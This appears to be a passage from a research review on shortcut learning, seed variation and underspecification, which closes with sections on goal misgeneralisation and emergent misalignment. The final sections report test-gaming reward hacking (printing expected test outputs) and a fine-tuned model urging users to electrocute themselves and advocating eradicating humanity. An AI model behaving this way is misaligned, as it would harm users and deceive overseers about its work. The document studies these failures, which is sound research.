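*Predictive multiplicity* means that models in this set give conflicting answers about the same case. It can occur without any shift in the data. Suppose two models each misdiagnose 10 of 100 patients, and each diagnosis is either "ill" or "healthy". The models never disagree if they misdiagnose the same 10 patients, but they disagree on 20 if their errors don't overlap. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary test images despite almost identical accuracy.

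Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured this in medical imaging in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of image, 50 for each combination of data and architecture. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which at least two of the 50 disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. For patients whose images the networks disagreed on, the diagnosis could depend on which random seed the developer used.

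However, some of the disagreement between these "equally valid" networks reflects real differences in quality that a small test set could not reveal. The breast ultrasound test had only 156 images, so accuracies could differ by up to 16 points without counting as significantly different. Lockfisch and colleagues also relied mainly on whether confidence intervals overlap, which is a conservative way to detect differences. When they used a test that compares two networks image by image, only 12% of the other networks in one abdominal CT group were indistinguishable from the best one.

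One remedy is to run several networks and refer a case to a doctor unless they all agree. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and stable, but left some patients without an automatic prediction. There may also be a legal reason to measure disagreement. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, which an average score does not supply.

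### Do large pretrained models still vary?

BERT has 340 million parameters and dates from 2018, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of current models. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that average scores become fairly stable across training runs as models get larger, but particular behaviours can still vary widely.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. On individual multiple-choice answers, though, agreement between runs was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Scores for gender bias varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that unreliable benchmarks caused this, and not real differences between models. The same caution applies to any stress test with few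 or poor questions.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the next-word probabilities of models from the same collection. Models with different seeds became less alike during part of training, although every model kept improving. The larger models later grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. On rare words, models diverged more at the end of training than at the start.

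Fine-tuning a larger model can give very stable scores. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters, on mathematical reasoning with three seeds. The final standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 points on a mathematics test and at most 1.6 points on the other accuracy tests, which included science and following instructions. But results can be stable in one respect and vary in another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), all three seeds produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also varied, so this is not a clear example of equally good models behaving differently.

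The closest recent repetition of D'Amour and colleagues' result is in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model with 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. They did this with six seeds, starting from the same weights each time. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The run with the best audiobook score did worst on Common Voice. Common Voice is harder, which explains part of the spread, but harder audiobook recordings produced much less variation.

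An 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points, though it had only three seeds, which would tend to narrow the range. For the smaller model, going from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clean speech increased the variation between seeds. Going to 960 hours with more varied recordings reduced the variation but did not remove it. It is unclear from this experiment whether the reduction came from the amount or the variety of data.

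None of these experiments pretrains a model as large as today's largest from scratch, which would be very expensive to do repeatedly. A cheaper, related method changes the prompt instead of the seed. Different layouts of the same questions give similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions, which *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls *prompt multiplicity*.

### Mistakes that every run shares

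Retraining cannot expose a shortcut that every run learns. If a model's behaviour varies across random seeds, the data and pipeline do not fully determine it. Behaviour that stays the same may be required by the task, or the learner's simplicity bias may lead every run to the same rule when several rules fit the training data.

The two-feature linear model, trained without conflicting examples, is a case of the latter. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fitted the training data perfectly, including the core rule (1, 0), but training from zero always ended at the shortcut-reliant weights (0.2, 0.4). Starting from random weights between −0.01 and 0.01 would change either final weight by at most 0.012. A developer could therefore retrain this model a thousand times and see almost no variation, even though the problem is badly underspecified.

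Lockfisch and colleagues found the same limit with chest X-rays. Their networks all misclassified some images in the same way, so requiring agreement did not catch these errors. Methods that make models agree do not remove this risk either, because the models can agree on a wrong answer. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests one such method, which makes the predictions of two conflicting models almost identical.

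Fine-tuned models can also share mistakes because they usually start from the same pretrained weights. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes language models' cognitive biases mainly to pretraining, though fine-tuning can shift them. Changing only the fine-tuning seed could therefore leave the same bias in every model. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as a conservative way to detect underspecification, since they changed little besides the seed. Varying other routine choices, such as the optimiser or batch size, might produce models that differ more.

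In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) search for alternatives more directly by training several models together and penalising them for relying on the same features. For each input, they calculate each model's gradient, which measures how its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The penalty for a pair of models is the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients, so it is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the linear model, the rules (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) both fit the data and have perpendicular gradients, so this penalty would allow one model to use only the core feature and the other only the shortcut.

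With images, two gradients can also be perpendicular because they differ in meaningless ways, such as sensitivity to isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the ways natural images vary. On a task of answering questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave the same answers on most of the data but relied on different parts of the images. The method also found useful features that ordinary training had ignored, but it does not identify the intended rule. The developer still needs shifted data or knowledge of the problem to choose between the models.

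## Experiments: planting a shortcut and trying to remove it

Training several models can reveal different rules that fit the data, but someone still has to recognise which are shortcuts. Researchers can make this easier by planting the shortcut themselves. They arrange the training data so that an incidental feature usually agrees with the label, then test the model on examples where the feature and the label conflict. A model that relies on the feature gets these examples wrong.

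### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known planted shortcut is in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
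|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Classifying these images by background alone gives the right label 95% of the time. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on them with standard training, the model classified every training image correctly and scored 97.3% on a same-distribution test. But its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 60.0%. Such failures barely affect the average because the rare groups are so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so a 40% error rate among them lowers the average by less than half a point.

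Enough training on conflicting examples forced the linear model described earlier to adopt the core rule, because it had no other way to fit them. A large network can instead memorise the few exceptions and keep using the background for new images.

### Texture and shape

Researchers can also create a conflict between features that normally occur together. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the textures of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four ImageNet-trained networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other networks.

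Training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn shape. One network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show a whole object, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

To make texture useless for classification, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time and was more accurate than the standard network under almost every distortion they tried, except blurring. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

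Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this network classified by shape only 20.5% of the time, about as often as the standard one, so greater reliance on shape does not seem to explain the gain.

### Word overlap in language

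In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using three simple rules, each of which accepts a hypothesis because of how its words appear in the premise. They built a test called HANS from examples where these rules often fail.

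| The rule accepts a hypothesis that | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The pilot thanked the nurse. | The nurse thanked the pilot. |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The nurse beside the pilot laughed. | The pilot laughed. |
| is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the pilot slept, the nurse laughed. | The pilot slept. |

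McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of such sentence pairs, did very poorly on HANS. Among them was BERT, then one of the best language models. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) repeated the test with three fine-tuned copies of BERT, which averaged 52.4%, when always answering "implied" would score 50%. RoBERTa, a later model with more extensive pretraining, averaged 74.5%, so better pretraining can weaken a shortcut without any special remedy.

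### Shortcuts in newer language models

Planted shortcuts can still mislead more recent models. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) added a marker to the start of every negative film review and to no positive ones, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to recognise negative reviews. On a test that balanced the groups, its accuracy fell from 87% before fine-tuning to about 51% after. This looks like simplicity bias, because the original model's 87% shows that the reviews themselves carried most of the information. Sun and Troitskii, however, describe the marker as the only signal available to fine-tuning.

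Models can also have shortcuts from their original training. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, asked six models that had not been fine-tuned for the task to grade solutions to maths problems, and added a user's opinion of the solution to each prompt. When the opinions tended to be wrong, the models' average AUC was 0.113, far below chance.

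In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), the shortcut was a patient's gender. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital notes and asked whether the patient had each of 16 diseases for which they judged gender irrelevant. Changing a single gender word altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

None of these models has more than 12 billion parameters, so the results do not show how often the largest current models make the same mistakes.

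### Optimising the worst group

If a developer knows the shortcut and can label the groups, she can train directly for the worst one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, minimises

max over groups g of E[loss | group g]

The algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, which it adjusts during training:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss in group g)

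It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to update the network, so a group with a high loss has more influence on the update. The step size η controls how quickly the weights change.

Minimising the worst group's training loss, as Group DRO does, often achieves little by itself, because a large network can reduce its loss on every training example to nearly zero, including those in the worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, models were trained to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

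Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting all the training data, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The network then has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective influences which ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data, compared with 97.5% and 84.6% for group DRO.

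With settings chosen from a wider search, Group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%.

A simpler method is to show the network each group equally often. This came close on Waterbirds, with 88.0% in the worst group. On MNLI, where words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction, it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4% and Group DRO's 77.7%. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others, while Group DRO reduces a group's weight once the network does well on it.

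Group DRO also depends on complete group labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training reached 60% accuracy on the rare groups in Waterbirds. Group DRO did no better with only some of the group labels, but reached 83% with all of them.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network may recognise birds well even when it relies on the background. They trained one network on images where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when they tested it with mixed backgrounds and 94% when they replaced every background with plain grey.

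The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. If those features already describe the bird, the problem is mainly in the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the earlier layers and train a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This takes minutes, but someone has to label the groups in that set.

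They compared the method with others on Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which a model can use mentions of groups such as Muslims or women as a shortcut for predicting "toxic". The table below gives the worst-group accuracy, followed by the average, for each dataset.

| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
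|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it needs group labels | Nowhere | Tuning | Training and tuning | A small held-out set |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

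The size of each gain depends on the baseline. Ordinary training scores 74.9% in the worst Waterbirds group here, but it scored 60.0%, 63.7% and 6.7% under the settings that Sagawa and colleagues tried. Group DRO's advantage could therefore be as small as 17 points or as large as 85.

The networks for Waterbirds were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have started with useful features. However, networks trained from scratch gave similar results on artificial images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object below. Some ignored the harder object completely in their predictions, yet a new last layer could recover it from their features. The new layer failed to recover it when the digit always matched the label and the harder object was a photograph of a car or truck.

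Retraining the last layer can't supply a feature that the earlier layers lack. Retraining ResNet-50's last layer on the repainted ImageNet images raised its preference for shape from 21.4% to only 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can also discard a useful feature before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the new classifier on features from all layers.

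### Inferring the groups

Labelling the groups can be expensive, so other methods try to infer them. Just Train Twice trains a first network, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely members of the rare groups, and gives them more weight when training a second network. Fazla and Hashemi also train two networks, pushing the first towards the shortcut by giving more weight to examples it already fits well, then training the second to learn what the first missed. They use the two networks' losses to choose a small, informative set of examples. Ordinary training on 10% of the Waterbirds training data, chosen this way, gained 11.33 points in worst-group accuracy.

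Grouping images by a pretrained model's similarity scores may not find the right groups. Fazla and Hashemi show pairs of bird images that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, scores as very similar because their backgrounds match, even though the birds are quite different.

Many methods that infer groups for training still use true group labels to choose their settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore separates methods that need labels only for validation from fully unsupervised ones. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every model in its comparison by worst-group accuracy, which a developer cannot measure without knowing the groups. It did this even for models trained without group labels.

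### Searching for the shortcut

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, tries to discover the shortcut as well as the groups. A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. For example, a program might check whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "never". The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then has a language model rewrite examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and measures how much the classifier's answer changes.

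On MNLI this produced ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern that neither model used was strongly associated with a label (odds ratio 10). A correlation in the training data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses it.

The patterns can then define the groups used to correct the model. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer with these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy with hand-labelled groups.

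On HANS, however, retraining the last layer did not help. The best method there was a *product of experts*, which during training combines the main model with a small model that receives only the shortcut patterns. The main model then gains little from learning those patterns. A version of this method raised BERT's score from 52.4% to 65.0%, although the results varied considerably between seeds. On CivilComments, the same version reached only 64.7% in the worst group.

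The effect of better pretraining also depended on the task. RoBERTa did much better than BERT on HANS, but with ordinary training it scored 3.3 points lower than BERT on the worst-performing CivilComments group.

New methods can look weaker when other researchers test them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports that its method, SCER, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested SCER on CivilComments with BERT, it reached 67.1%, behind last-layer retraining. The comparison was not entirely equal, because SCER received one combined indicator for all the patterns instead of separate groups.

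### Learning from several environments

A developer may not know the shortcut but have data from several hospitals or cameras. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) for this situation in 2019. It looks for features Φ(x) that have the same relationship to the label in every training environment e:

E[y | Φ(x), environment e] is the same for all e

Suppose the background matches the bird type in 90% of the images in one collection and 80% in another. Because this relationship changes, invariant risk minimization (IRM) should train the model to ignore the background. The model can still use the bird's shape if shape predicts the label equally well in both collections. In practice, developers add a penalty to the loss that grows when the best final classifier differs between collections.

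Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran nine algorithms for learning from several environments on seven datasets. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods across the datasets. They also argue that such a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. This choice is difficult because validation data from the training environments can favour models that use the shortcut, and data from the test environment would not be available in practice.

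*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a test in which the shortcut correlated positively with the label in training and negatively in testing. Ordinary training scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and Group DRO 21.2%. The other 11 established methods scored between 20.3% and 27.6%, and the paper's own method scored 59.9%.

This is consistent with Group DRO's success on Waterbirds, where the groups separated examples that agreed with the shortcut from those that conflicted with it. If the groups are whole environments and the shortcut works in all of them, improving performance on the worst environment still rewards using the shortcut.

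*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests another reason for the poor results. Adding a penalty can make the model fit even its training environments less well, and this may do more harm than the penalty does good.

IRM also has a theoretical weakness. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that, in a linear setting, IRM can fail unless there are more training environments than independent incidental features.

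For example, suppose each photograph has two incidental features, a background and a watermark, and both bird types are equally common. In one environment the background matches the bird type 90% of the time and the watermark 80%. In the other, these figures are swapped. If the features' errors are independent, both features are right in 72% of cases in each environment, both are wrong in 2%, and they disagree in 26%. The number of features that point to "waterbird" therefore has a stable relationship to the label, although neither feature does on its own. This count satisfies IRM's condition and lowers the loss, so IRM will use it, and the model will fail if the two correlations later reverse.

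Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a non-linear model can come very close to satisfying IRM's condition in training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model on data that differ enough from the training data.

### Correcting a model after training

When a developer cannot retrain a model, Sun and Troitskii propose editing the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights. They split each matrix of changes into components ordered by size (a *singular value decomposition*) and keep only the largest. Across three models and four datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. In the abstract, they claim to shrink the gap by up to five times, but a 68% reduction is only about three times.

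The edit needs no labels, but Sun and Troitskii used a test with known groups to choose the best setting they reported for each model. For the film reviews with the planted marker, the edit helped only by undoing the fine-tuning.

Sakib and colleagues adjust a model's final answer according to how its preferred answer develops from layer to layer. If the preference strengthens, they push the final answer towards it. In some cases where it does not, they push the final answer away from it. If the preferred answer differs between early and late layers, they leave the final answer unchanged. On the hospital notes, this corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. The method does not require knowing what the shortcut is, but much of the problem remained.

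If the shortcut is known, Matton and colleagues edit the input instead. For a maths solution with a user's opinion attached, they create a version with each possible opinion, ask the model about all of them and average the answers:

prediction = Σ_s w_s × (model's answer with the shortcut set to s)

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the best weight w_s is the probability of shortcut value s in the training data, given the relevant content of the input. Because these weights depend on the training data, a developer can't, in general, recover them from the model's answers and unlabelled test data.

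Suppose there are only two opinions, and the model gives a solution a 95% chance of being correct when the user endorses it and 5% when the user rejects it. Two different training histories could produce these answers.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that users endorsed | 95% | 99.7% |
| Incorrect solutions that users endorsed | 5% | 50% |
| Best weights (endorsed version, rejected version) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.05 |
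| Chance that this solution is correct, ignoring the opinion | 50% | 90.5% |

In history B, an endorsement is weak evidence that a solution is correct, because users also endorsed half of the incorrect solutions, so the solution itself must have been convincing. If correct solutions were also more common in history B, the model could give identical answers to every question under both histories. Unlabelled solutions may not distinguish the two histories, since they don't show which solutions are correct.

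Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights, including equal ones, rank the inputs as well as the best weights do, although the probabilities may be wrong. The best weights can be recovered if the model has also learned how common each input was in training and the edits change only the shortcut.

The experiments partly support this analysis. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths solutions with a strong link between opinion and label, then reversed the link. For models that had learned to predict the whole text, the AUC was 0.062 without correction, 0.700 with equal weights and 0.745 with weights estimated from the model. For models that had learned to predict only the label, the AUC was 0.676 with equal weights and 0.654 with estimated weights, compared with 0.791 after training on balanced data, so the idealised assumptions did not fully hold.

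### Known shortcuts and unknown ones

Researchers who plant a shortcut can find out what a model relies on, because they know the intended rule and can vary the incidental feature separately. They can also vary how often the two agree. But most remedies use some knowledge of the shortcut to define groups, choose settings or edit the input.

Fixing a known shortcut can leave another in place. Suppose a developer balances Waterbirds by background, but a watermark appears on 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds against both backgrounds. A model that uses only the watermark will be right 90% of the time in all four groups. Its worst-group accuracy is then close to the 91.4% that Group DRO achieved.

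Automatic discovery reduces this risk but can also miss patterns. On CivilComments, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight labelled identities but not for "male" or "female". It finds only patterns that a short program can express, which excludes many differences in topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on six kinds of data that developers use to test reward models, which score chatbot answers. For one kind, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether those data contained no shortcuts or only shortcuts that a short program could not express.

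## Experiments: agents and language models that learn an unintended rule

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, but an agent can take a series of competent actions towards the wrong goal. In an unfamiliar setting, for example, it may still avoid obstacles on its way to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. They argue that it may be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can cause worse outcomes than an incompetent one would by accident.

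### A wrong reward and an ambiguous one

These agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely.

Sometimes the reward defines the wrong task. Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent for passing a fixed set of tests. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs earns full reward without solving the intended problem. More training will only make the agent better at the wrong task.

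In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but several goals earn the same reward in every training episode, so the problem is underspecified. We can distinguish this from a flawed reward by scoring the agent's unwanted behaviour with the original reward. The program that cheats on its tests still scores highly, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly because pursuing that goal no longer earns a high reward in the new setting.

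### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses a video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the level. A computer generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In the training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

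The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training. The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so retraining would not have revealed the ambiguity.

An agent that runs to the right will touch many coins on its way, so the raw success rate can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, so the difference could plausibly come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

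When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The agent's behaviour fits "go to the wall" as well as "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested which rule it followed by using a wall that the agent could pass through, and the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent also had a second network, the *critic*, which estimated future reward and guided the training of the network that chose the actions. The critic, however, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different wrong goals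 from the same rewards.

Other games produced similar results:

| Training | Changed setting | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reach a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Open chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

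In the second game, nothing in the training data shows whether colour or shape matters, so choosing the gem is a mistake only because the designer intended something else. In the third, collecting keys helped the agent get the reward and happened more often than the reward itself. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn such goals because the goals are simpler than the intended ones or give more frequent feedback.

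They also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | goal R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | fixed rule d) × prior(d)

An agent's goal has misgeneralised if its reward is low but its behaviour is more probable on the assumption that it is pursuing a goal than on the assumption that it is not. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location was about 8 million times more probable under the first assumption. For a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the test gave only a 7% chance that it was pursuing a goal. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and somebody has to choose the prior over goals.

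### Searching the web because of a tag

An agent can also learn to use a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, where a web search helps, and half were maths problems, where running Python code helps. They added an irrelevant cue to the factual questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

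The agent then received maths problems with and without the cue. The difference in how often it searched the web measures the cue's effect. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of maths problems.

| Cue | Searches on DeepMath, with cue / without | Searches on GSM8K, with cue / without |
|---|---|---|
| A line resembling a web index entry | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
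| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
| A tag reading "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

Before training, none of these cues changed the search rate by more than half a point.

A test that checks only final answers could miss unnecessary searches. The web index line raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points, while accuracy was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it. The reward partly explains these searches, because it gives full marks to a correct answer even when the search before it was pointless.

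The effect depended on how reliable the cue was. When the cue was answer tags, the effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points if all the questions with the tags were factual, 11.7 points if 80% were, and zero if 70% were.

When Yang and colleagues instead attached programming cues, such as a notebook header, to the maths problems, the cues had little effect. During training, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely changed on maths. They infer that shortcuts form only for tools an agent has learned to use well. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning also mattered.

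These explanations are tentative. The experiments used one model, one seed per condition and 30 training steps, and the researchers did not vary competence separately from the type of task. Small effects are also hard to interpret, because even an agent trained without cues used Python 5.3 points more often on one factual test when a programming cue was present.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary:

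reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

This reduced the cue's effect to at most 0.3 points without lowering accuracy on maths. But the reported results for this reward cover only maths problems, where searching is unnecessary, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can make a language model behave in ways that none of its training examples show. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

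One interpretation of the result is that the training examples fit two rules. The narrow rule is "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and the broad one is "be an assistant that harms its users". Both produce the same answers on the training prompts but different ones when a user asks how to make money.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier finding that supports this reading. The effect weakened when the prompts gave an educational reason for the insecure code. Someone who supplies bad code for a lesson is being helpful, so those examples fit the broad rule less well.

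Other cases are harder to explain this way. Domingues and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues later produced emergent misalignment from individually harmless facts that together implied a persona. Tan and colleagues produced it with unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model still "perceives" malign intent in these examples, but it is unclear why it would.

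Training seems to favour the broad rule. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a narrow alternative. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data about as well while staying better aligned on other questions.

### Rival explanations and replications

Researchers disagree about why the narrow examples have such broad effects. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains, and they have found patterns of internal activity that control it. Others emphasise the intent or context that the data imply, or properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each account rests on different data, models and training methods, so the existing results are not enough to choose between them. The accounts may also be compatible, since an existing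 persona could make the broad rule easy to learn.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a prediction of the persona account by fine-tuning models to misbehave while a prompt assigned them a character. In some runs, the researchers first trained the model to respond the same way in character as it does by default. Misbehaviour then spread more widely in all nine conditions than without this step. For a character called Competitor trained on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the step reduced "narrowness", a measure of how confined the behaviour is to its training context, from 34.6 to 2.0 points.

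The spread from one subject to another also follows a pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared, for example, how often models trained on unsafe medical advice gave such advice with how often they gave unsafe advice about home repairs. After a standard transformation of the rates, the results for each pair of subjects lay close to one line across model families and sizes, provided that fine-tuning updated all the layers. This suggests that the effect is not specific to particular models, though it does not explain the cause.

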